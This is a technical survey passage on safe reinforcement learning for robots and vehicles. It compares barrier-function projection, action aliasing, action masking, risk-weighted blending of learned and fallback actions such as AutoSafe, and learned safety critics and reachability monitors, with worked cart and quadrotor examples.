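RL-CBF allows for error in its model by fitting a Gaussian process, which gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, to the difference between the model's predictions and the measured motion. The quadratic program then requires the barrier condition to hold at the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range. If no permitted action satisfies the condition, the program allows a violation ε but penalizes it heavily. Cheng and colleagues prove that, as long as ε stays below a fixed limit, the system remains with high probability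 in a slightly larger set, where h ≥ −ε/η.

Correcting an action does not by itself guide the policy. If the policy steers at an obstacle and the quadratic program corrects the action to avoid it, the next update still starts from the policy that steered at the obstacle. RL-CBF therefore trains a second network to reproduce the sum of past corrections and adds its output to the policy's proposal before the quadratic program checks the total. This builds the corrections into the policy without differentiating through the quadratic program, so learning continues from the corrected behaviour.

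Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF on a simulated pendulum, using a model that overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The pendulum stayed within its angle limits throughout training, and by the end the program no longer had to correct anything. The method also kept the fourth car in a line of five at a safe distance, while the same learning algorithms without barriers led to crashes in almost every trial. In both tasks the designer supplied the safe set in advance, which is much harder to do for a complicated machine.

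BarrierNet, which Wei Xiao and colleagues published in 2023, puts barrier conditions into a differentiable quadratic program at the end of a network. Training also adjusts parameters of those conditions, so the network can learn how early to intervene in each situation.

### Action aliasing

Differentiating the projection reveals a problem. When the constraint is active, the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the executed action changes with the proposal, is

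∂φ/∂a = I − nnᵀ/‖n‖²

This matrix removes the part of any change that points along n and keeps the rest. Suppose a robot on a floor approaches a wall, and the barrier condition limits its forward acceleration to −0.5 m/s². A proposal of 1 forwards and 0.3 sideways becomes −0.5 forwards and 0.3 sideways. Changing the forward part to 0.9 has no effect on the executed action, while changing the sideways part still does. The policy update is

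∇θ J = E[ ∇θ π(s) · ∂φ/∂a · ∇Q(s, φ(s, a)) ]

so the actor gets information about the sideways acceleration but none about the forward one. If two constraints meet in a corner, the robot loses both directions. The cart has only one direction to lose, so projection gives its actor no more information than replacement does.

Markgraf and colleagues call the underlying phenomenon action aliasing. They show that when the set of safe actions is convex, projection maps all unsafe proposals directly outward from the same boundary point to the same executed action. These proposals therefore lead to the same next state and reward, however unsafe they are.

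The same problem arises when the filter stays in the environment, because the critic then scores proposals, and all aliased proposals have the same true value. For the cart, every proposal from −0.5 to 1 leads to the same result, so a perfectly trained critic has zero gradient over that range. Markgraf and colleagues call this a "flat-lining critic". They illustrate both cases with a single state of a quadrotor balancing task, in which the best action was safe. After 50 updates, the policy with the filter in its environment still proposed unsafe actions, and the policy with a built-in projection had not improved in the direction normal to the boundary.

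A real critic's errors may leave a slope where the true value is flat, and that slope can still move the policy. The Jacobian's zero, however, is exact no matter how good the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect action aliasing to do more harm when the projection is inside the policy than when it is outside, and their experiments support this.

### When the two arrangements are equivalent

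Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have equal optimal value functions, so in principle the best achievable result is the same. In both, the state leads to a proposed action, projection turns the proposal into the executed action, and the executed action leads to the next state and reward. The arrangements differ only in whether the projection belongs to the policy or to the environment. Every safe action is its own projection, so neither arrangement rules out a safe policy that the other allows. Like the theorem of Oh and colleagues, this result concerns the best policy that exists and does not show that training will find it.

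The equivalence is exact throughout training for algorithms, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), that sample actions from the policy's distribution and use a critic that scores only states. These algorithms make a proposed action more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than the critic's estimate. The calculation uses the probability of the proposed action, the rewards and the values of the states, and none of these changes when the projection moves from the environment to the policy. Two runs with the same initial parameters and the same random draws therefore make identical updates.

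The choice matters for algorithms whose actor follows the gradient of a critic that scores actions. Markgraf and colleagues analyse such algorithms for deterministic policies. They leave out SAC, but it also differentiates its critic with respect to the action, so its gradient should lose the same direction when it passes through a projection.

### Three ways to restore the missing direction

When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

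penalty = w·‖a − φ(s, a)‖²

For the cart with a limit of −0.5, a proposal of 1 receives a penalty of 2.25w and a proposal of 0 receives a penalty of 0.25w. The critic therefore has a slope where it was flat. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often gave better results than constant penalties or no penalty.

This penalty need not lower the best achievable return, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the safe action directly. But if the best action lies on the boundary of the safe set, exploration noise will often push the proposal past it, and the policy may learn to aim too far inside. This may partly explain why a large penalty per intervention ruined performance in Thumm and colleagues' navigation task.

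A reward penalty does not solve the problem when the projection is inside the policy, because the critic's gradient still passes through the projection's Jacobian. Several designs instead add the squared distance between the proposed and projected actions to the actor's loss, which Markgraf and colleagues call a per-sample loss. Its gradient bypasses the task critic and pulls the proposal back towards the boundary. This pull fades to zero as the proposal reaches the boundary, so the policy can stop there even if a better action lies further inside. The loss also measures only the present correction, not any later corrections the action may lead to.

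Markgraf and colleagues propose addressing both weaknesses with a second critic, the penalty critic, which estimates the discounted sum of future penalties that follow from a proposal. The actor follows the task critic's gradient through the projection and separately moves the proposal to lower the penalty critic's estimate. Since the penalty critic scores the proposal itself, its gradient does not pass through the projection's Jacobian. If a proposal on the boundary would lead to further corrections in the next few steps, the penalty critic can push it into the interior.

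The better remedy depends on where the best action lies. In tests, the penalty critic did better when doing the task well mostly also meant staying safe, as in balancing, and the per-sample loss did better when the shortest route passed close to obstacles.

### SAFTER

A barrier function such as d − v²/2 is rarely available for a robot that sees its surroundings for the first time. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026), a filter for the four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, builds one from simulated braking while the robot is moving. The policy sets forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second, and a separate controller moves the legs.

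At each decision, the filter works through the following steps:

1. A laser scanner measures distance in 120 directions. Each measured point gives a margin that is positive if the point lies outside an ellipse drawn around the robot.
2. The filter simulates the robot braking from its present speed, and calculates the 120 margins at 20 moments over the next 4 seconds. This gives 2,400 future margins.
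3. It adds margins for the present state, for the limits on the commands, and for the end of the braking manoeuvre, where the robot must have enough clearance for any motion that remains.
4. It combines all of these into one margin and projects the command onto the single barrier condition that results.

An ordinary minimum would combine the margins correctly, but its gradient jumps when a different obstacle becomes the nearest. SAFTER uses a smooth minimum instead:

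smooth minimum = −(1/κ) · log Σ e^(−κc)

The sum runs over all margins c, and a larger κ brings the result closer to the true minimum. With κ = 10, margins of 0.2 and 0.3 combine to about 0.17. The smooth minimum is never above the true one, so if it is positive, every margin is positive. This also makes the filter slightly more cautious than necessary, and more so when there are many margins. The gradient of the smooth minimum is a weighted average of the individual gradients, here with weights of 73% and 27%, so the smallest margin has the most influence.

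The robot cannot change its speed instantly, so Cinun and Hu include the current speed command in the state and let the filter adjust an input that pulls the command towards a new value. A distance then has relative degree two with respect to that input, so they use the high-order construction for the present margins. The future margins don't need it, because the current speed affects where the simulated robot will be.

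The final problem has one linear constraint regardless of the number of margins, so the closed form above solves it exactly. SAC trains the policy through the solution's exact Jacobian, while the critic scores the executed command. Whenever the constraint is active, the Jacobian removes one of three directions from the gradient. Ignoring the correction in the gradient is apparently worse, since when Cinun and Hu replaced the exact Jacobian with the identity matrix, the trained robots did much worse in unfamiliar surroundings.

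The safety theorem applies to a simplified model of the robot under continuous control and assumes that some input always satisfies the combined condition. It covers the braking manoeuvre only at the 20 simulated moments, so a thin obstacle could in principle fall between two of them.

### PS2-RL

Simulated braking suits a robot that is safe when it stops, but a quadrotor in fast flight needs a more elaborate fallback manoeuvre. The quality of that manoeuvre determines how much freedom the task policy has, so PS2-RL, a method from Yun and colleagues, learns the fallback first.

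The method starts with a small region around an equilibrium, such as steady hovering, and a linear controller that provably keeps the system there. The region is much like the ellipsoid in the Simplex design. A fallback policy is then trained to reach the region from further away. A run that arrives safely after N steps scores β^N, with β slightly below 1, and a run that fails or never arrives scores 0. The fallback therefore learns to arrive safely and to take quicker routes when several are safe.

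The recoverable states are those from which a simulation of the fallback reaches the small region within a fixed time T without breaking a safety limit. This set is controlled-invariant by construction, because following the fallback keeps the system in the set until it reaches the small region, where the linear controller takes over. This requires no proof about the learned network, and a poor fallback only makes the set smaller.

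For the cart, simulating full braking gives a closest approach of d − v²/2, which is exactly the margin from school physics.

In the second phase, the task policy trains with a projection as its last layer. This layer simulates the fallback from the present state and calculates how each point of the simulated path would shift if the state changed slightly. This turns every safety limit along the path into a linear constraint on the present action. The quadrotor's layer has 110 constraints on four control inputs, so it needs a numerical solver instead of the closed form. In the exact formulation, the fallback's action always satisfies the constraints, so the projection always has a solution. A limit on altitude can be used unchanged because the present action affects altitude later in the simulation. This avoids the problem with relative degree.

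Yun and colleagues prove that the executed actions are safe whatever the network proposes, if the system starts in the recoverable set. They also prove that a network with this layer can approximate any continuous policy that satisfies the constraints. These results do not remove action aliasing. When several constraints are active at once, the Jacobian can be zero along several directions, so gradient-based training may not find a good policy even if the network can represent it.

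In one simulated task, a quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top was above a 3 m ceiling. All the test flights stayed below the ceiling. The average position error was 0.59 m with the learned fallback and 1.34 m with a hand-designed one, mainly because the learned fallback could recover from many more states near the ceiling. When Yun and colleagues trained a policy without the projection and added it afterwards, the flights were still safe but tracking was 41–45% worse. This is good evidence for training with the correction in place, but it does not show that the gradient through the layer was responsible, since the policy could also have adapted to a filter in the environment.

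The guarantee requires an accurate, deterministic model of the dynamics, either as equations or a differentiable simulator. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware and leave uncertain dynamics to future work.

### Policies that need no correction

Aliasing arises because projection maps many proposed actions to the same safe action. A policy that can output only safe actions avoids this. Action masking, which is common when actions are discrete, removes unsuitable actions before the policy chooses. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends masking to continuous actions.

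The simplest version rescales the policy's output to the safe range. For the cart at v = 1 and d = 1, the safe accelerations run from −1 to −0.5. An output u between −1 and 1 becomes the acceleration −0.75 + 0.25u, so an output of 1 gives −0.5 and an output of 0 gives −0.75. Different outputs always give different actions, and the derivative is 0.25 instead of 0. Earlier work did this for ranges with a separate lower and upper limit for each action, and Stolz and colleagues allow more general shapes.

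Projection by quadratic program needs only a list of the constraints that define the safe set, whereas masking requires knowing the shape they enclose, often including its centre or edges. The mask's derivative also shrinks with the safe range, so the policy again gets almost no information near the boundary of the recoverable set, where only full braking remains.

*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by letting the policy choose between controllers instead of actions. The quadcopter has a table of feedback gains, the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to each kind of error. A network scores each entry in the table and selects gains to suit the moment, such as strong ones during a manoeuvre and gentler ones near hover. Every set of gains in the table stabilises the vehicle, so random exploration means trying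 different stable controllers.

In simulation, none of the 40 test flights became unsafe, even when the gains were chosen at random. Compared with random choice, the trained selector earned a better average reward (−1,873 versus −2,353) and switched gains less often (about 27 times per flight versus 987).

The proof is weaker than these results suggest. Tsai and colleagues derive a separate ellipsoid for each set of gains and show that the vehicle stays inside it while those gains are in use. They do not show that one ellipsoid works for every set of gains, and switching between stable controllers can make a system unstable.

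For example, switching between two controllers can make the cart hit one of its walls, each 1 m from the centre, even though either controller alone would bring it to rest at the centre. The controllers are a = −x − 0.05v and a = −0.2x − 0.05v. Suppose a selector uses the first, stronger controller whenever the cart moves towards the centre and the second whenever it moves away. A cart released from rest at 0.3 m swings out to 0.59 m on the other side, and on the next swing it would reach 1.17 m, so it hits the wall. The simulated quadcopter had to keep each choice of controller for a minimum time, which makes such rapid switching less likely, but the proof does not use that rule.

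A single ellipsoid that the system cannot leave under any controller in the table would close the gap. For a fixed table, a designer could search for one with a semidefinite program like Seto and Sha's, using the same matrix P for every controller, and drop any controller that makes the search fail.

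## The case for blending learned and safe actions according to risk

Blending avoids action aliasing in a simpler way than masking does, because it doesn't require a description of the whole set of safe actions. One safe action is enough, and the machine executes a weighted average:

executed = (1 − λ)·proposed + λ·safe

When the intervention weight λ is below 1, changing the proposed action changes the executed action by 1 − λ times as much. If the safe action is full braking (−1 m/s²) and λ is 0.5, a proposal of 1 m/s² makes the cart coast. If the policy lowers its proposal to 0.8 m/s², the cart brakes gently at 0.1 m/s², and the learner can find out whether this works better than coasting.

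The average of an unsafe action and a safe one may still be unsafe, so safety depends heavily on how the designer sets λ, the weight on the safe action. Supporters of risk-based blending want λ to stay near 0 well inside the safe region and reach 1 at its boundary. Engineers had mixed hand-designed and learned controllers for years before Cao and colleagues built AutoSafe around this rule in June 2026. Most earlier designs aimed at faster or more reliable learning, and none set the mixture according to the distance to danger.

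### Fixed mixtures

The simplest way to mix two actions is to add them. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) taught a robot arm to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A conventional controller can easily move a gripper to a known position, but contact and friction between the blocks are hard to model. The arm therefore executed the sum of a hand-designed controller's output and a learned correction, called the residual. RL trained only the residual.

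The real arm learned the task in under three hours. With the standing blocks straight, the hand-designed controller succeeded in all 20 attempts, both alone and with the correction. With the blocks misaligned, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts alone and in 15 of 20 with the correction.

Johannink and colleagues name exploration as a safety concern in manufacturing, and a competent controller makes early behaviour more sensible. But their method adds the learned correction to the hand-designed controller's action without weighting either one or monitoring safety. If the controller brakes the cart at −0.8 m/s² and the correction is +1 m/s², the cart accelerates at 0.2 m/s², whether the wall is 10 m or 10 cm away. Some mistakes were acceptable on the real arm because its low-level controller tolerated contact.

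Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a weighted average. Their algorithm, CORE-RL, has a regularisation strength k and executes

executed = 1/(1 + k)·proposed + k/(1 + k)·hand-designed

With k = 4, the hand-designed action has a weight of 0.8. The average is also the action that minimises

‖executed − proposed‖² + k·‖executed − hand-designed‖²

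when the exploration noise is the same in every direction. The hand-designed controller therefore acts as a regulariser, which discourages the result from straying too far from a reference.

The main aim of CORE-RL was to make training more reliable, because runs that differ only in their random numbers often produce very different policies. Blending cuts the variance between runs by a factor of (1 + k)², or 25 at k = 4, but it introduces a bias. If the hand-designed controller is far from optimal, the blend cannot fully reach the best policy, however well the learned part performs. In a simulated cart-pole task, where a cart has to balance a pole, values of k around 4 worked best. Runs varied widely and performed poorly with much smaller values, while much larger ones left the policy too little room to improve.

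CORE-RL also comes with a stability theorem, which treats the learned part as one more disturbance. If the hand-designed controller is robust to disturbances, the system settles into a region around its operating point and stays there throughout training. The region shrinks as k grows, but model errors also add to its size, and no value of k removes their contribution. A designer would still have to check whether the region fits inside the safety limits.

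### Weights that follow confidence

A constant weight is wasteful once the policy has become good, so CORE-RL can also adjust k at every step. It uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the critic predicted and what happened:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

k = k_max·(1 − e^(−C|δ|))

The designer chooses k_max and C. A large error suggests that the critic's estimates are unreliable in this part of the task, so the hand-designed controller gets more weight. The calculation uses the previous step's error because the current error depends on a state the system has not reached yet.

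However, a critic can be confident about an unsafe state. If it has learned that the state leads to a crash, it predicts the outcome accurately, so δ is small and the hand-designed controller gets little weight. A good policy would usually avoid that state, but exploration noise could still take the system there.

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, use a steadier measure of confidence. They train ten SAC agents and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. The policy and the hand-designed controller each supply a Gaussian distribution over actions, and the method multiplies the two. The mean of the result is a blend in which the hand-designed action has the weight

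λ = σ²_policy / (σ²_policy + σ²_hand)

Suppose the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the hand-designed controller outputs −1 m/s², and σ_hand is 0.5. If the ten agents' outputs nearly match and σ_policy is 0.1, then λ is about 0.04 and the cart accelerates at 0.92 m/s². If their outputs differ widely and σ_policy is 1.5, then λ is 0.9 and the cart brakes at 0.8 m/s².

Blending worked well for policies transferred directly from simulation to real robots. On two routes through a cluttered office, the learned policy alone collided both times. The hand-designed controller finished the routes in 274 and 277 seconds, and the fused controller took 135 and 117. A robot arm reached its goals in 98.2% of trials with the fused controller and in 78.6% with the learned policy alone.

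The designer has to choose a minimum for σ_hand, and in practice σ_hand usually equalled that minimum. In the navigation task, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. With lower values the hand-designed controller dominated and the policy never learned, and with higher values the controller gave too little guidance. Rana and colleagues also report that the agents' outputs sometimes agreed at the start of training because all the untrained networks produced outputs near zero. This made the policy look confident before it had learned anything, but a few updates corrected the problem.

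Averaging two confident but opposed actions can be unsafe. If a robot approaches a pillar and one controller steers left while the other steers right, the average action drives the robot straight into the pillar. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a design that avoids this by running either the learned policy or the fallback at each step, never mixing them.

### Weights that follow reward or cost

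Another option is to learn the weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to output λ for each state. The method is named RL-AR, but Cao and colleagues call it AdaLam in their comparisons. The safe action comes from model predictive control (MPC). At each step, MPC uses an estimated model to find the best sequence of actions within the safety limits, then executes only the first.

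The weight on MPC starts close to 1 in every state. Training then moves it towards the value that maximises the critic's estimate for the blended action:

λ(s) = argmax over λ of E[ Q(s, (1 − λ)·proposed + λ·safe) ]

Adjusting the blend according to risk can remove the bias of a fixed blend. If the learned policy converges to a unique optimal policy and model predictive control (MPC) would choose a different action, giving MPC any weight makes the action worse, so the best value of that weight, λ, is 0.

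Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR in simulation on two blood glucose control tasks, a chemical reactor and a cart-pole. In five runs, it never failed in the first 100 training episodes of any task. Plain SAC failed in 19 to 99 of those episodes on average, depending on the task. Residual learning on top of an MPC controller failed in about 4 to 8.

These results depend on a reasonably accurate model. In one glucose simulation, Tian and colleagues varied two patient parameters, and failures appeared only when both were at or below three-eighths of the values MPC assumed. In every failure, the inaccurate model led MPC to choose a harmful action.

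RL-AR has no safety monitor, so λ rises near danger only if the critic predicts that this will increase the return. Tian and colleagues argue that λ stays high in rarely visited states because they contribute few updates. Their argument is convincing for a table with a separate entry for each state, but less so for a neural network, where updates from familiar states can also lower λ in unfamiliar ones. Cao and colleagues report that violations increased sharply in their tests as the weight fell.

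Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, tie the intervention to predicted harm and use no fallback at all. A regulator network multiplies each component of the proposed action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. This amounts to a blend in which the safe action is always zero and each component has its own weight, 1 − ρ. The regulator learns by minimising

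w₁·Q_c(s, ρ·proposed) − w₂·log ρ

Here Q_c is a second critic that estimates future safety costs, and w₁ and w₂ are constants. Without the logarithm, the regulator could reduce the cost by shrinking every action to zero. If the predicted cost is proportional to the size of the action, written cρ, the best factor ρ is w₂/(w₁c), capped at 1. Below that cap, doubling c halves the factor.

The method suits tasks in which large actions cause the harm. On simulated walking robots with a speed limit, it reduced the total cost by up to 126 times compared with an earlier method. Some violations still occur because the cost critic has to learn from them. In one set of training runs, the cumulative cost reached 412 after a million steps. The separate factors mattered on the simulated humanoid, which failed to learn when one factor scaled the whole action.

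A zero action is not always safe. If the regulator scales the cart's acceleration down to zero, a cart already moving towards the wall keeps its speed and hits it. Dawood and colleagues leave constraints that do not depend on the action's size to future work.

### How AutoSafe produces an action

AutoSafe combines a blend with a safety monitor and a fallback that the designer has analysed in advance. At each time step it works as follows:

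1. The monitor converts the state into a margin Δ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means clearly safe, and 0 means that the system is at the boundary. The fallback calculates a safe action from the same state.
2. The policy network outputs the mean and standard deviation of its proposed action, together with a number p, the sharpness, which sets how late and how suddenly the fallback takes over. The network may also use information that the fallback does not have, such as camera images.
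3. A fixed formula calculates λ from Δ and p.
4. The controller draws a proposed action, blends it with the safe action and executes the result.

By default, AutoSafe uses the Simplex design's ellipsoid as the monitor and its linear controller as the fallback, but it could use others. Each motor usually has a permitted range, and an average of two values in that range is also in it, so the blend stays within the motor's limits without solving an optimisation problem.

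AutoSafe trains with ordinary SAC. The critic scores the executed action, and its gradient passes back through the blend. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the update for the part of the network that proposes actions is

∇θ J = E[ (1 − λ(s)) · ∇θ π(s) · ∇Q(s, executed) ]

Unlike projection, blending keeps every direction of the gradient, but it shrinks them all. A tenth of the gradient remains at λ = 0.9, and none remains at λ = 1, as under replacement. The advantage over replacement is that as the policy approaches the boundary, it still gets information about how to avoid a full takeover.

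### Less exploration near danger

Blending also reduces exploration noise as risk rises. If the proposed action has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the executed action is also Gaussian, with

mean = (1 − λ)μ + λ·safe

variance = (1 − λ)²σ²

Cao and colleagues treat λ as a function of the state alone. If λ also depended on the randomly drawn action, the executed action would no longer be exactly Gaussian.

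When the cart is 0.7 m from the wall, its policy has a mean acceleration of 0.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3, and it exceeds the safe limit about one time in 12. Blending in full braking with a λ of only 0.2 lowers the mean to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.24, so the cart exceeds the limit about one time in 670. If the blend lowered only the mean, the cart would exceed the limit about one time in 114.

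### The smallest sufficient weight

How large λ needs to be depends on how much risk the designer accepts. Cao and colleagues start with a chance constraint, which limits the probability of executing an unsafe action in each state to a tolerance δ. They score each action with a margin that is negative when the action is unsafe. Let μ and σ now be the mean and standard deviation of this margin under the policy's proposals, and let m be the margin of the safe action.

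The derivation assumes that the margin changes in a straight line between the proposed action and the safe one. The blended action then has a mean margin of (1 − λ)μ + λm and a standard deviation of (1 − λ)σ. The chance constraint holds if the mean is at least q standard deviations above zero:

(1 − λ)μ + λm − q(1 − λ)σ ≥ 0

The quantile q depends on the tolerance, and for a Gaussian margin and a tolerance of 5% it is 1.645. If μ is already at least qσ, no intervention is necessary. Otherwise, the smallest λ that satisfies the condition is

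λ* = (qσ − μ) / (m − μ + qσ)

The numerator is how far the policy falls short of the required safety, and the denominator is how much safety switching completely to the fallback would add.

Suppose the proposals have a mean margin of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the safe action has a margin of 0.5. The shortfall is 1.645 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.229, so

λ* = 0.229 / (0.5 + 0.229) ≈ 0.31

Blending reduces the share of unsafe actions from about 31% of those proposed to 5% of those executed. A tolerance of 1% would raise λ* to 0.42. At the original tolerance, a weaker fallback with a margin of 0.2 would raise λ* to 0.53, because each unit of weight on the fallback adds less safety.

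The straight-line assumption is nearly exact for the cart over a single time step, but it fails for the robot in front of the pillar. Steering left and steering right both have a positive margin there, but the action halfway between them causes a collision. Cao and colleagues calculate how much extra weight is needed if the margin deviates from a straight line by at most ε. In the numerical example, an ε of 0.02 raises the required λ from 0.31 to about 0.46. The correction is useful for slight curvature, but with a pillar in the way, ε could be so large that only the fallback's own action is safe enough.

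### The formula that AutoSafe uses

AutoSafe doesn't calculate λ* while it runs. Cao and colleagues consider it unreliable to estimate σ and choose a tolerance for every state during training. The formula also requires a margin for each possible action, whereas the default monitor scores only states. They therefore keep the general shape of the result and use a simpler rule:

λ = (e^(p(1 − Δ)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

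The weight is 0 at Δ = 1, rises steadily as the margin shrinks and reaches 1 at Δ = 0. The sharpness p determines where most of the rise happens:

| Safety margin Δ | λ at p = 1 | λ at p = 5 | λ at p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | nearly 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.28 | nearly 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fallback has half the control by the time the margin falls to 0.38 when p = 1, but only at 0.03 when p = 25, so the rule then behaves almost like a switch.

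The formula no longer includes the uncertainty σ, so a noisy policy and a steady one get the same λ if they have the same margin and p. The rule therefore does not enforce a 5% limit or any other chosen tolerance. The derivation explains why λ should rise as the margin shrinks, but it does not validate the specific curve AutoSafe uses.

Suppose the cart from the Simplex example is again between two walls at x = 0.6 m, moving outwards at 0.4 m/s, with the same ellipse and fallback, but the policy keeps proposing full acceleration. A Simplex filter with a threshold of 0.3 allows +1 m/s² for one 0.1 s step and then brakes at 0.82 m/s². With p = 5, the blend produces accelerations of about 0.67, 0.16 and −0.38 m/s² over the first three steps, so the cart is slowing down by the third step without a sudden reversal.

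A smooth blend interferes even in states that are perfectly safe. It changes almost every safe action, whereas the theorem of Oh and colleagues requires a perfect filter to leave them all unchanged. When the cart is at the centre of the track and moving at 0.5 m/s, its margin is 0.5 and the fallback brakes at 0.5 m/s². With p = 1, the cart can then accelerate at no more than 0.43 m/s², although full acceleration for one step would be safe. With p = 5, the limit rises to 0.89 m/s².

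The policy can partly compensate by exaggerating its proposals. For example, it proposes about 0.95 to obtain an acceleration of 0.4 with p = 1. This works only until the proposal reaches the motor's limit, so some safe actions remain out of reach. The limit is also useful, because without it a policy could learn to cancel out the fallback everywhere except at the boundary.

### What the sharpness parameter learned

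A low p restricts the policy in safe states, while a high p brings back the abrupt takeover that blending was meant to avoid. AutoSafe learns to set p for each state through an extra output of the policy network, and a squashing function keeps the value between 1 and 25. Cao and colleagues chose the upper limit to give the policy enough freedom inside the safe region.

Training adjusts p along with the rest of the network, through the executed action. The objective has no separate safety term, so p moves towards whatever value raises the critic's estimate plus SAC's bonus for randomness. The bonus favours a high p because the executed action becomes less random as λ rises.

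RL-AR also learns its weight from the return, but AutoSafe limits what the learner can change. λ is 1 at the boundary for any value of p. If the monitor outputs a margin of zero or less, a hard trigger gives the fallback full control. A monitor that can score individual actions may also activate this trigger when the proposed action itself is unsafe.

Cao and colleagues examined the learned p in a cart-pole task where the fallback always steered towards the centre of the track and the target was at the centre, 0.1 m away or 0.2 m away. p was higher when the target was further from the centre, so the fallback had less weight at the same margin. This suits the task, since a fallback that pulls away from the target lowers the return. However, p can also rise because the fallback conflicts with the task, even if the danger is the same. A strong enough conflict could push p towards 25 and make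 the takeover abrupt again.

In the recorded cart-pole runs, λ rose mainly after the margin fell below about 0.3. A simulated quadrotor needed stronger and more frequent intervention. Its state has twelve variables instead of four, and small deviations in several of them can together reduce the margin quickly.

The evidence that p needs to be learned is modest. Cao and colleagues compared the learned p with two schedules that raised it during training, one linearly and one exponentially. All three performed about equally well on the cart-pole, blood glucose control and a four-legged robot, and only the quadrotor showed a clear benefit from learning p. However, the learned p settled at a different level in each task, so setting it by hand would probably take some trial and error for each new task.

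## The case for learning the monitor and the fallback from data

AutoSafe learns how late its fallback takes over, but the designer still has to supply the fallback and the monitor. Both usually depend on a model of the machine, but some machines have no good model, and others have too many state variables for anyone to calculate a recoverable set. Advocates of learned safeguards therefore train the monitor and the fallback much as they train the policy, from recorded or simulated experience.

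Dynamic programming over a grid of states, the standard exact method, is practical only up to about six variables. For a simulated two-legged walker with 17 variables, a grid with 100 intervals per variable would have 10³⁴ cells.

### Safety critics and Recovery RL

A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely the system is to fail after a given action. It learns from recorded steps, much as a task critic does. If a step ends in failure, the training target is 1. Otherwise the target is the discounted risk of what comes next:

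target = γ · Q_risk(s′, a′)

Recovery RL, which Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021, learns both the monitor and the fallback. The monitor estimates the risk of each proposed action. If the estimate is above a threshold, a recovery policy that has learned to choose actions with low estimated risk replaces the proposed action with its own.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) object in *RECREG* that this critic estimates the risk of the task policy and the recovery policy acting together. Suppose the cart could still brake safely after the proposed action, but the task policy would probably accelerate again and the filter might fail to block it. The critic would rate the action as risky, although the recovery policy alone could keep the cart safe. The filter therefore intervenes more often than necessary.

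The discount factor can cause the opposite error. With γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in 100 steps has an estimated risk of only about 0.37.

### Learning when to take over

Recovery RL uses a fixed threshold to decide when the fallback acts. In *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023), a second agent, the safety agent, learns when to intervene. The task agent maximises the ordinary reward. The safety agent has one policy that chooses safe actions and another that decides at each step whether to take over, after seeing the task agent's proposed action.

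The safety agent maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( −L − c·(1 if it intervenes, otherwise 0) ) ]

where L is the cost of a safety violation and c is a fixed charge for each intervention. Without the charge, the safety agent would have no reason to give up control. With it, the agent should intervene only when doing so lowers the expected cost of violations by more than c. If a crash costs 10 and c is 0.1, an intervention is worthwhile when it reduces the probability of a crash by more than one percentage point, leaving discounting aside.

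This separates safety from the task reward but does not impose a hard constraint. The safety agent has no incentive to prevent a risk smaller than the penalty for intervening, even if the designer would want it to.

Mguni and colleagues prove that a form of Q-learning finds the safety agent's best response to a given task policy, and they extend the convergence result to linear function approximation. Neither result bounds the number of violations. In theory, the safety agent could decide when to intervene by comparing two learned values, but learning those values and the decision together was unstable, so Mguni and colleagues trained the intervention policy separately with SAC.

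DESTA was tested on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task in which the craft committed a violation whenever it drifted too far sideways. Over five runs, DESTA had the lowest violation cost of the methods compared, both during and after training. The same design can protect an existing policy. In a route-finding task, the task agent was a standard shortest-path algorithm, and only the safeguard was trained. These are small problems, and the results do not show whether the approach works on a machine with dozens of joints.

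### Learning the safety margin itself

A safety critic that learns only from failures gets no direct signal until one occurs. Learned reachability uses a measurement available at every step, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The critic estimates how small that distance will get if the fallback takes over at the next step and avoids obstacles as well as possible.

Let ℓ(s) be the present distance. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, give the underlying equation in terms of harm. With the signs reversed, so that high values mean safety, it is

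Q(s, a) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The worst moment of a run is either now or later, so the equation takes the smaller of the current margin and the worst later margin. It takes the maximum over actions because the fallback will choose the best one available. For the cart moving towards a wall, the best value is d − v²/2, the margin from the school-physics calculation. A learner can in principle find this value without being given the formula.

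The equation has an awkward property. If all distances are above −5, a critic that outputs −5 everywhere also satisfies it. Jaime Fisac and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a discounted version, which has only one solution:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s) + γ·min{ ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Discounting makes the estimate too optimistic because it gives extra weight to the present distance. Suppose the cart is 0.5 m from the wall and the best value at the next step is −0.01 m, so a crash is unavoidable. With γ = 0.95, the equation gives about +0.016, which looks safe. With γ = 0.99, it gives −0.005, which correctly indicates a crash. Raising γ therefore helps, as does requiring the estimate to exceed a small positive number.

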